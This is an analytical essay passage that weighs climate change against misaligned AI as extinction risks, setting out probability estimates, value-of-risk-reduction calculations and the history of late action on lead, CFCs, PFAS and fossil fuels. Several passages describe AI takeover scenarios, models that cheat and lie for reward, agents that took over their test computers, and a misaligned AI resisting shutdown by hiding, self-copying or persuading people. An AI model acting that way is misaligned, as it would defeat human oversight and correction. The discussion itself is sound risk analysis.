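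The case for extinction through pollution or the loss of species is weaker still. People depend on insects, soils and forests, so damaging them will do great harm. However, the conservation researchers Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza found growing scepticism that the loss of biodiversity threatens humanity's existence. They think civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as a 90% loss of biodiversity happened. Some synthetic chemicals interfere with hormones, and researchers have linked them to falling fertility. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it is too early to call this an extinction threat but wants more research.

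Climate change is still a large problem. Economic models that add up the damage in each sector suggest that 4 °C of warming would reduce world income by about 5%, and models that estimate the total directly from past weather and growth give figures as high as 25%. Poor countries near the equator, which did the least to cause the warming, would lose the most. A donor who cares most about injustice or present suffering could therefore give to climate work without believing that climate change might cause human extinction.

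### Read's case for treating climate breakdown as existential

In *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed ‘long-termism’*, the philosopher Rupert Read argues that many longtermists misjudge climate change because they don't consider it a fully existential threat. He wants to keep open the possibility that it is a "white swan", a threat to our existence that people can see coming. He also complains that longtermists want more technology, surveillance and economic growth, which he thinks caused the ecological crisis. He suggests that the wisest long-term plan might be to reduce humanity's technological power on purpose.

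However, people can foresee warming without knowing whether it will end humanity, and Read doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. Calling the threat expected makes evidence for warming seem like evidence for extinction too.

Read's proposal to reduce technological power is more interesting, because it would also lower the risk from AI. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI companies should probably slow down now. Read's argument therefore works well against people who want to build AI faster to solve climate change, but much less well against the donor, who is considering funding research that AI companies might otherwise neglect.

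### How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe

Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a hundred times his estimate for climate change. His estimate for all existential risks combined was 1 in 6, most of it from AI. His main concern was misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not want. Only part of the field shared this concern then. Many AI scientists still consider such a catastrophe highly unlikely, but several of the warnings have become much more urgent.

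Christiano helped invent a standard method for training AI on human feedback, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026 he said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He does not expect them to go that fast, so he hopes the true figure is much lower.

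Infobae reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the podcast host's summary of Christiano's forecast that, unless development slows, there is a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it is compatible with a lower chance that a takeover happens.

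| Source of the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord, 2020 | Human extinction from an engineered pathogen in the next century | 1 in 30 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the next century | 1 in 10 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause in the next century | 1 in 6 |
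| Survey of 2,778 AI authors, 2024 | Extinction or something equally bad from advanced AI | Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave it at least a 10% chance |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control of AI | 4% within one year, 15% within three |

These estimates are of different events over different periods, so averaging them would not be meaningful. They are also judgements. Christiano admits that he has no mathematical model or set of similar past events, and that any number is a subjective opinion. Climate estimates rest on much better measurements, but the probability of extinction from climate change is also a judgement.

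AI could still be the larger risk even if Ord's estimates are far off. If his figure for AI is ten times too high, the chance is 1%, which is still ten times his figure for climate change. The two would be equal only if his climate figure were also ten times too low. Somebody could believe both things, but each needs its own argument.

### Reasons to distrust the AI estimates

Some people think climate warnings deserve more trust than warnings about AI because of their record. Researchers who checked 17 early climate projections found that all of them correctly forecast warming and that 10 closely matched its rate. AI researchers, in contrast, spent decades promising too much. A British government report in 1973 described widespread disappointment in the field, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after spending about $850 million and achieving little. Stories of superintelligent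 machines also resemble old religious prophecies, with a sudden end to history and, for some people, immortality in a new body. The argument is that such prophecies have always failed, so we should discount the ones about AI.

The comparison between climate forecasts and AI forecasts is less fair than it looks. Climate scientists correctly predicted the amount of warming, but forecasts of extinction from climate change are as untested as forecasts of extinction from AI. Environmental movements also tend toward apocalyptic thinking. The old complaint about overpromising in AI is out of date too. According to figures that Christiano gave in Toronto, the share of jobs that AI systems did acceptably, in a set of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each, rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. A resemblance to religion may explain why people enjoy a story about AI, but it is poor evidence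 about what a computer system will do.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a more careful objection to the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power, which is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will want it. Thorstad agrees that power is useful but thinks this proves very little. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we need to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

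Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show this. Researchers have trained systems that learned the wrong goal, but these were simple, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests it should have opened with them. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

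Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They shuffle an agent's values, so that it might want an outcome it previously disliked. They prove that keeping options open, which usually means avoiding being switched off, is at least as good as the alternative under most of these shuffles. Thorstad replies that we can learn little from this about an agent that people have trained. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Many possible people would rather rob her, but that doesn't make him likely to become one of them.

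These criticisms are strong, but a gap in an argument for danger doesn't show that we are safe. If an engineer's proof that a bridge will fall contains a mistake, we still don't know that the bridge will stand. Price also thinks the burden of proof should be much heavier for those who want to set a possible extinction aside.

GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer and still act differently. In his lectures, Christiano argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The agents that took over the computers running their test fit this description, although they showed no sign of aiming to take over the world. Thorstad's doubts are a good reason to hold a lower estimate than Christiano's, but they would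 have to be almost conclusive to bring it down to 1 in 1,000.

Experts disagree about the risk from AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews from one popular podcast. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction from AI. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, mostly because of different forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree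 about what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, but if the finding holds more widely, new evidence could change the order of priorities, which a moral rule about known harms could not do.

### Climate change as a cause of other disasters

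Even if climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone directly, it could make other disasters more likely or harder to survive. Failed harvests might start a war, and a country at war might take risks with pathogens or AI that it would otherwise avoid. A damaged civilisation would also have less money and attention for the next threat. *Extinction of the Human Species* gives the example of a world that can't organise a mission to deflect an asteroid because it has just had a nuclear war. If civilisation collapsed for some other reason, the survivors would have to rebuild in a worse climate, because carbon dioxide takes hundreds of thousands of years to return to its natural level.

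A small effect of this kind could matter more than the direct risk. Ord's total for all causes is one in six. If climate change makes the other dangers 1% worse, it adds about 1 in 600 to the total, which is more than Ord's figure for climate change. If it makes them 10% worse, it adds about 1 in 60.

It is hard to know whether the effect is that large. Conflict researchers agree that climate has so far been a weaker cause of civil war than poverty and weak government, but they disagree strongly about the future. If climate change led to a war between states, it would most likely do so by damaging farming and causing civil conflict. This is easier to imagine between India and Pakistan than between the United States and either Russia or China, because those countries' disputes have little to do with harvests. In rough models, the chance that warming causes a war that leads to existential catastrophe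 is about 1 in 100,000, and it comes near 1 in 1,000 only under pessimistic assumptions. These models are based on so little research that they are not much better than organised guesses.

Climate change can only multiply a danger that already exists, so anyone who puts the climate first because it makes other catastrophes more likely has to accept that those catastrophes are a serious danger. Without Ord's 10% for AI, the same 1% relative increase would add about 1 in 1,500 to the total risk instead of 1 in 600.

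If Christiano is right that much of the danger could come within a few years, cutting emissions now will do almost nothing to reduce it, because the temperature in 2029 will be nearly the same whatever a donor does today. Engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons will probably remain dangerous for many decades, which leaves more time for a stable climate to help. Even so, a donor worried about a war between India and Pakistan could instead pay for work on relations between the two countries.

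### How lasting danger changes the value of removing a technology risk

Planetary harm could also lower the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, though many people would expect the opposite. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that reducing a risk is often less valuable in a more dangerous world, because saving humanity from one threat is worth less if another will probably destroy it soon afterwards.

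Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and let r be the background risk, the chance per century of extinction from all causes other than the one the donor is trying to remove. If humanity gets through the present century, it can expect to survive 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r centuries, including this one, so the future is worth v/r. Removing a one-off 10% chance of losing that future is worth about 0.1 × v/r.

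| Background risk per century (r) | Expected centuries (1/r) | Value of removing a one-off 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100v |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10v |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1v |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.5v |

Preventing the same AI catastrophe is therefore worth a hundred times as much in a world with a background risk of 0.1% per century as in one with a risk of 10%. If later centuries are better, perhaps because more people live in them, prevention is worth more in both worlds, but the increase is far larger in the safer one.

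Lasting planetary risk is part of r. Suppose all other background dangers total 0.001 per century and planetary harm adds another 0.001, which is Ord's climate figure repeated in every century. Then r doubles, and the value of removing the AI risk falls from 100v to 50v. It would fall to 1v only if planetary harm had almost a 10% chance of causing extinction in every century. But if other dangers already total 0.1, an extra 0.001 from the climate makes almost no difference.

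This alone does not put the climate first, because a high background risk reduces the value of removing a one-off climate risk in the same way. 1v is still the value of a century of human life, so preventing an AI catastrophe would be well worth doing even in a very dangerous world. Thorstad himself accepts that some work on extinction risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

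The calculation supports climate work more strongly if a planetary risk would last and people can remove it permanently. When r is 0.002 and half of it, or 0.1% per century, comes from planetary harm, ending that half for good doubles humanity's expected future from about 500 centuries to about 1,000. That is worth 500v, ten times as much as removing the one-off 10% risk from AI, because the planetary risk would otherwise recur every century.

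However, the result depends on the planetary risk staying at the same level for hundreds of centuries unless we act now. Carbon dioxide lasts that long, but later generations could adapt to the heat or remove the gas from the air. The result also depends on the other dangers being small. If those dangers add up to a risk of 0.1 per century, permanently removing a planetary risk of 0.001 is worth only about 0.1v.

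People who think both that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable usually reply that the danger is temporary. They think humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has powerful technology but has not yet learned to control it, and that the risk will become very low if we survive. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing the risk if it is 20% per century during this period and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 16v if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty, where v is the value of one century of human existence.

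Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short, because future technology will probably be more powerful than ours. He rejects the hopes that people will become much wiser, that richer societies will spend enough on safety, and that settling other planets will protect us in time. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by helping people manage every other risk. That is a large omission for this question, because many people who fear AI also believe that well-controlled AI would do this. If they are right, controlling AI well would lower r as well as remove a one-off danger.

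### Whether talk of AI extinction distracts from present harms

Read thinks interest in far-off technological threats is taking money and attention away from better long-term thinking. Other critics say that talk of extinction from AI distracts from the harm AI does now, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the second claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

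Researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

Headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.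 In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry and that a headline about extinction uses it up. But the immediate harms in the experiments were all from AI and did not include climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other social problems were, but did not report the results in their article. They also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and hearing the same message for years may have a different effect.

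The experiments also didn't require anyone to spend money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, notes that the effects on funding, institutions and regulators remain an open question. Voters can worry about both climate change and AI, but a foundation that gives money to AI safety can't give the same money to climate work, and a parliamentary committee has limited time.

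### Where the next dollar does more

In the early 2020s the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on climate change, and philanthropists were giving around $10 billion. Spending on AI safety has grown since then but is far smaller. Even if it now totals $10 billion a year, which is a generous assumption, that is a hundredth of the world's climate spending. If the two problems are equally large, and a 1% rise in spending solves the same fraction of either, the next dollar does a hundred times as much good spent on AI safety as on climate change.

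The donor could still favor climate work for several reasons. They might think that AI research has only a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe, or that AI companies will pay for any useful research themselves. They might also reject expected value as a guide when the probabilities are so uncertain, and prefer a gift that will almost certainly do some good.

Much of the trillion dollars in climate spending goes to things like solar panels and electric cars, which already attract investors, while cleaner ways of making steel and cement get much less. The group the donor is considering works on those two industries, so the comparison should use what the world spends on making them cleaner. If that is also around $10 billion a year, the hundredfold advantage of AI safety disappears, and the choice depends on how likely each catastrophe is and how much each group can do about it.

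## What past environmental harm shows about how people handle dangerous technology

The toxicologist who spent thirty years watching untested chemicals reach the market expects AI companies to behave in the same way. Her reasoning is the argument from the record, and it has three steps:

- People kept using profitable technologies long after learning that they were harmful.
- The causes of that behaviour still exist.
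- People will therefore probably do the same with more powerful technologies.

The argument works even if climate change has almost no chance of causing human extinction, because a chemical that harmed only a few thousand people can still show how companies and governments respond to a warning. A single counterexample doesn't refute it, since the conclusion is only about what people will probably do. The argument's strength depends on how often people acted in time in past cases and how closely those cases resemble the risks from advanced technology.

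### Five warnings and what followed

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped the company's new engines from knocking, which happens when petrol ignites too early. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee recount that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about this, Midgley replied that it had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. In October 1924, five workers at one New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning within days of each other. An alcohol additive worked equally well, and experts judged it cleaner, but it was likely to be much less profitable. Leaded petrol spread around the world, and countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s.

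Midgley went on to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs. They strengthened it to a full phase-out in 1990. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

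Advisers to President Lyndon Johnson warned in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate, and an Exxon scientist briefed the company's managers in 1977. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes later compared the internal forecasts that the company, now ExxonMobil, made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and judged between 63% and 83% of the forecasts accurate. In public, the company stressed how much scientists did not know. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in Beijing in 1997 that waiting twenty years to act was highly unlikely to make a significant difference to temperatures in the middle of this century. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone. Governments have signed several climate treaties since then, but carbon dioxide levels are still rising.

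Persistent fluorinated chemicals, known as PFAS, make pans non-stick and fabrics waterproof, and many of them hardly break down in nature. In a 2023 study of industry documents, Nadia Gaber and colleagues report that DuPont's head of toxicology found in 1961 that such materials enlarged the livers of rats, and advised handling them with extreme care. In 1980 DuPont and 3M learned that two of eight pregnant workers exposed to one of the chemicals had babies with birth defects. In a memo the following year, DuPont said it knew of no evidence of such defects. In 2009 countries restricted one of the best-known PFAS under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. They have since added a few of the thousands of others.

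Radioactive waste is the least clear of the five cases, because stored waste from power stations has so far hurt very few people. Long-lived waste can stay harmful for 100,000 years or more, which *The problem of moral philosophy and intergenerational equity* points out is far longer than any dynasty has lasted. In 1957 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended burying it in salt. That year a tank of waste exploded at a Soviet weapons plant and contaminated a large area of the Urals. In 1976 a British royal commission advised against a large nuclear programme until someone had shown a safe way to contain the waste, and Hansard's *Nuclear Power and the Environment* records that all 15 members who took part in the inquiry signed the report. Finland has since built a deep repository for spent fuel, but most countries still use temporary stores. The Long Now Foundation reports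 a plan to keep the fuel from a closed power station at San Onofre, California, in 75 sealed tubes beside the beach until 2049.

| Case | First serious warning | Effective control | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | From the 1970s in rich countries, nearly everywhere by 2012 | 50 to 90 years |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 to 1990 | 13 to 16 years |
| Fossil fuels | 1965 | None yet | More than 60 years |
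| PFAS | 1961 | A few compounds since 2009 | 48 years for those few |
| Radioactive waste | 1957 | Permanent disposal in very few places | Nearly 70 years in most countries |

The dates are debatable, but no reasonable choice of dates makes the delay short in more than one or two of the cases. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but he expected people to welcome this, so 1965 is a fairer date for a warning. DuPont's toxicologist wrote for colleagues, and regulators never saw the memo, so they could hardly have acted on it.

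### Why people acted so late

In all five cases, the people who profited were mostly not the people who were harmed. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil jointly owned the business that made the lead additive, and children breathed the lead. *Nuclear Deterrence*, which applies the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work on climate ethics to nuclear weapons, calls a good "front-loaded" when its benefits come right away but most of the damage comes later and falls on third parties. Coal and non-stick pans are also front-loaded goods.

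A delayed harm is hard to notice as well as easy to ignore. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the problem. By then, refineries and engines would depend on the fuel. The British scholar David Collingridge later described this as a general dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become expensive to change.

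Companies also spread doubt. Needleman and Gee describe how General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test leaded petrol on animals, on condition that the additive's maker could comment on and approve drafts before publication. Bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. The day after the fifth New Jersey worker died, the bureau reported no danger to the public. Critics, including the Surgeon General, objected that it had tested too few animals for too short a time. Henderson refused to join the research while General Motors was funding it, and soon afterwards lost his contracts with the bureau and with Standard Oil. For decades almost nobody outside the industry studied the subject.

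Some of this doubt was honest. In 1925 nobody could have measured the effect of small doses of lead on a child's intelligence. The mistake was to treat the lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety when hardly anyone had looked.

The remaining cause is that nobody was in charge. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. Members of the Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and setting up a fund to help poorer countries switch. They had two advantages that climate negotiators lack: only a few companies made most of the CFCs, and those companies could sell the substitutes.

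These four causes do not apply equally to AI. The people who build it would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful that the makers of leaded petrol mostly lacked. This protection is only partial, because a company director who accepts a 1% chance of death in return for wealth and fame also accepts it for eight billion people who get neither. If the danger comes within a few years, delay matters less than it did with lead.

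The pattern of doubt is also different for AI, since some of the loudest warnings come from its makers. General Motors gave no such warning about leaded petrol. But Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that industry leaders called for a six-month pause in March 2023 and none followed. They describe a race between companies, intensified by competition from China, and found no international framework aimed at the risk of extinction. The lack of anyone in charge is at least as serious for AI as for the climate. The second step of the argument from past environmental harm therefore holds for competition and for harm that falls on others, but it is weaker for concealment.

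### How the choice of cases changes the forecast

If success means effective control within twenty years of the first serious warning, CFCs are the only success in five cases. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn this into a forecast. After s successes in n cases, the probability of success in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One success in five gives (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 29%.

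The rule assumes that, before we see any cases, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It therefore gives 50% when there are no cases, and never gives 0% or 100%. Five cases still leave a lot of uncertainty. On the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true success rate is between 6% and 58%.

How well people seem to have handled dangerous technologies depends heavily on the definition of success. If people have to act before serious damage happens, CFCs are a failure too, because the ozone hole had already opened when governments signed the treaty. Leaded petrol becomes a success if it is enough to bring the harm under control eventually.

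The choice of cases matters even more. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two volumes of cases like these, both titled *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001), covers 14 cases, including asbestos, benzene, acid rain and mad cow disease. The introduction to the second (2013) says that the first looked at a selection of hazards and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. The agency drew twelve lessons from the first volume. Studying cases where harm occurred is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but a poor way to measure how often people make them, because it leaves out the cases where people avoided harm.

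Such a sample leaves out cases of restraint, which are easy to find. The Tanner Lectures on Human Values gives two. In 1971 the United States decided not to build supersonic airliners, after fifty years of encouraging faster aircraft. In 1978 just over half of voters in an Austrian referendum rejected using a nuclear power station that the country had already built. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 until they had agreed on safety rules. The United States gave up a plan to dig harbours and canals with nuclear bombs. In 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, called for nobody to make them. These artificial microbes would be built from mirror-image molecules and might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

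| Way of counting | Successes | Cases | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control within twenty years | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| Control before serious damage | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| Control eventually | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| Control within twenty years, with the five cases of restraint added | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| Control before serious damage, with the five cases of restraint added | 5 | 10 | 50% |

The 58% figure deserves no more weight than the 29% figure, because the result depends on which cases are included. An optimist could add ten more cases of restraint, and a pessimist could add asbestos, benzene and tobacco. The cases also aren't independent, since DuPont was involved in three of the original five and one chemist was behind two.

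The two groups of cases differ in how much people already depended on the technology. In most of the cases of restraint, people gave up something that no large industry yet depended on; nobody was selling mirror bacteria, for example. The Austrian power station is a partial exception, since the money was already spent, but no Austrian home was using its electricity. In the five original cases, companies were already making the product and customers were already relying on it by the time the danger was widely known. AI is much closer to leaded petrol in this respect, and gets closer as more businesses come to depend on it, which is a better reason for pessimism than any of the figures in the table.

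### The parcel on the bus

Even if people usually pass on dangers, whether they are wrong to do so is a separate question. The philosophers Richard and Val Routley addressed that question for radioactive waste in a 1978 paper, reprinted in Attfield's *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008). They imagine a crowded bus carrying passengers and freight on a very long journey over bad roads. Early on, someone sends a parcel of poisonous, explosive gas to a distant stop, knowing that its thin container is unlikely to last that far.

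The sender could offer several excuses: the gas might not escape, the bus might crash first, the passengers might change to another bus, and ensuring a smooth ride is the driver's job. The main excuse is that the sender's firm made the gas as a by-product and can't afford a better container, and that the whole village will suffer if the firm closes. The Routleys think this explains the act but doesn't justify it, because people may not escape a problem of their own making by putting the lives of uninvolved strangers at risk.

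They also count against the view that we owe nothing to people in the distant future because we have no agreement or relationship with them. Even if we have no duty to help a stranger, it doesn't follow that we may rob one. Suppose scientists put a bomb into orbit, timed to kill everyone on Earth several centuries from now, just to test a piece of equipment. This would be monstrous even though the scientists could never meet their victims, because a duty not to harm people doesn't depend on knowing them.

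One objection is that a repository deep in ancient rock is nothing like a thin container. Waste managers also write in Nuclear Engineering International that the generations who profit from nuclear power should, as far as possible, pay for protection. The Routleys expected this reply. They doubted that everyone would use a safe method even if someone invented one, especially if it was expensive. The tubes on the beach at San Onofre support their doubt, as does a 2014 accident at an American repository for military waste, where a drum burst because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. However, when the Routleys wrote, people expected more than 2,000 reactors by the end of the century, and there turned out to be about 435.

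A more serious objection is that future people benefit too. The Routleys reply that nuclear fission might supply energy for 150 years, or about five generations, while its waste would put some 30,000 generations at risk. But this leaves out the warming that nuclear power prevents. Doherty (2025), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, argues that theological writers have given this benefit too little weight. If the alternative is coal, whose carbon dioxide affects the climate for a very long time, then both choices put later generations at risk. Taebi (2011), in *The Morally Desirable Option for Nuclear Power Production*, treats the duty not to harm later generations as one that other duties can outweigh. This seems right, and it is a good reason to reject the Routleys' conclusion about nuclear power while keeping their principle.

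Reason's *Do We Owe Future Generations Anything?* questions whether people who earn an average of $7,000 a year should give up income for people in 2100 who may earn between $66,000 and $107,000 and have better technology for dealing with climate change and nuclear waste. That is a fair point about a leak that rich and capable people could clean up, but it doesn't apply to a danger that could prevent those people from existing. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, argues that our responsibility is limited because we can't foresee much of what our actions will do, an argument that excuses Arrhenius more than it does the managers who read Exxon's forecasts.

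The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that a different energy policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries a completely different set of people would be alive. Someone poisoned by our waste would never have existed if we had chosen a safer policy, and may be glad to be alive. The passengers on the bus have no such reason to forgive the sender. But most people who think about Parfit's case still believe the risky policy is wrong. The problem also barely applies to AI, because most victims of an AI catastrophe in the next few years would be people who are already alive.

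An AI company is like a sender who gets on the bus with the parcel. This makes the sender less selfish and perhaps more careful, but the other passengers still haven't agreed to the risk. The sender could also say that the parcel might contain a medicine many of them need. Whether that justifies sending it depends on how likely the box is to break, how badly they need the medicine, and whether it could go on a later bus in a stronger box.

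### Jonas's rule about the worse forecast

Experts often disagree about whether a dangerous technology can be contained. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that when humanity's survival is at stake, the worse forecast should count for more than the better one. He accepted that people cannot avoid all risk, but argued that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's existence, even if they may gamble with their own life.

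In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), Jonas explained why a new rule was necessary. Earlier ethics assumed that human actions had a narrow range, so a person could know enough to act well. Because modern technology affects people far away and far in the future, Jonas concluded that people have a duty to find out about those effects. Midgley's reply to the Surgeon General is a clear example of failing in that duty.

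Some scholars credit Jonas with the precautionary principle, a claim that Bertrand (2019) examines. The version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 is weaker than Jonas's rule. It states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law, and that together with the human right to life it obliges states to regulate AI. Some governments would dispute this, and lawyers still disagree about the principle's exact content.

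The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a rule like Jonas's can forbid every option at once. If we imagine the worst result of building nuclear power stations, we should also imagine the worst result of burning coal instead. Stopping AI research might leave people without a defence against the next pandemic. Jonas could reply that his rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, which removes most of these conflicts. But someone who believes that only advanced AI can save us from a terrible pandemic will still use the rule to argue for building it faster.

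Jonas's rule of giving more weight to the worse forecast may also be unnecessary. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. Someone who trusts them equally would take the average, about 5%, which is half the worse forecast but 50 times the better one. The worse forecast therefore already has far more influence on the result, without a special rule. The rule makes a real difference only if we have good reason to trust the optimist more, and following it then means partly ignoring that reason.

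Critics also complain that false alarms do harm. Jonas's answer, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, is that a "prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". It would be unjust to laugh at the people who raised the alarm about CFCs just because the ozone layer survived. But someone whose alarm was baseless could give the same answer, so we need to check individual cases. For the European Environment Agency's second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of needless regulation and accepted only four as genuine. This suggests that false alarms are rarer than critics of regulation believe, though the researchers had to judge each case, and their count leaves out useful inventions that people abandoned out of fear without anyone noticing.

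People might also do dangerous things to obey the rule. Jonas himself wondered whether only a tyranny could prevent an ecological disaster. But a permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so following the rule also means taking the worst forecast about emergency powers seriously.

### Why acting late could be worse with AI

In several of the five cases, correction worked even though it came late. When countries took lead out of petrol, the amount of lead in children's blood fell quickly. The ozone layer is recovering. But repair was incomplete, since children whose brains lead had already damaged did not recover, and old lead remains in the soil. People acted decades late but still had time to learn from the harm, and lead and CFCs could not act to prevent their own removal.

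A misaligned AI could resist correction. Being switched off or retrained would get in the way of its goal, so it may hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. Correction might then fail just when everybody agrees it is necessary. An engineered pathogen is an intermediate case because it can't plan, but it spreads by itself and people can't recall it as they could a batch of spray cans.

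This difference makes the five cases a worse guide to what people will do. General Motors could survive being wrong about lead, and so could the United States. People may take more care when they know they will get no second chance. They may have done so with nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. A forecast of 29% for AI could therefore be too low, because it is based on cases in which mistakes were survivable.

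But the same difference makes acting late far more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance that people act late on a new pollutant, and a 5% chance that late action can't repair the damage to civilisation. The chance of permanent disaster is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%. Now suppose people are much more careful with a dangerous form of AI, so the chance of acting late is only 40%, but late action fails half the time. The chance of permanent disaster is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, which is nearly six times as high even though people handled AI better than the pollutant.

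Waiting for safety tests delays whatever good a technology would have done. Collingridge's dilemma also applies, since people may write the wrong rules for a technology they don't yet understand. For most inventions, it has been reasonable to fix problems as they appear, but that depends on people being able to see the problems and fix them. A donor who accepts this argument might prefer work that keeps correction possible, such as better ways to detect a model that is deceiving its users or to shut it down reliably, over attempts to predict exactly what will go wrong.

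### How fear of extinction could weaken prevention

The belief that humanity was doomed did not stop people from acting in any of the five cases. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that a danger of extinction could add this cause of delay. People discount the future, meaning they care less about a benefit the later it comes, partly because they may not live to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner use an economic model to examine how the risk of human extinction changes this.

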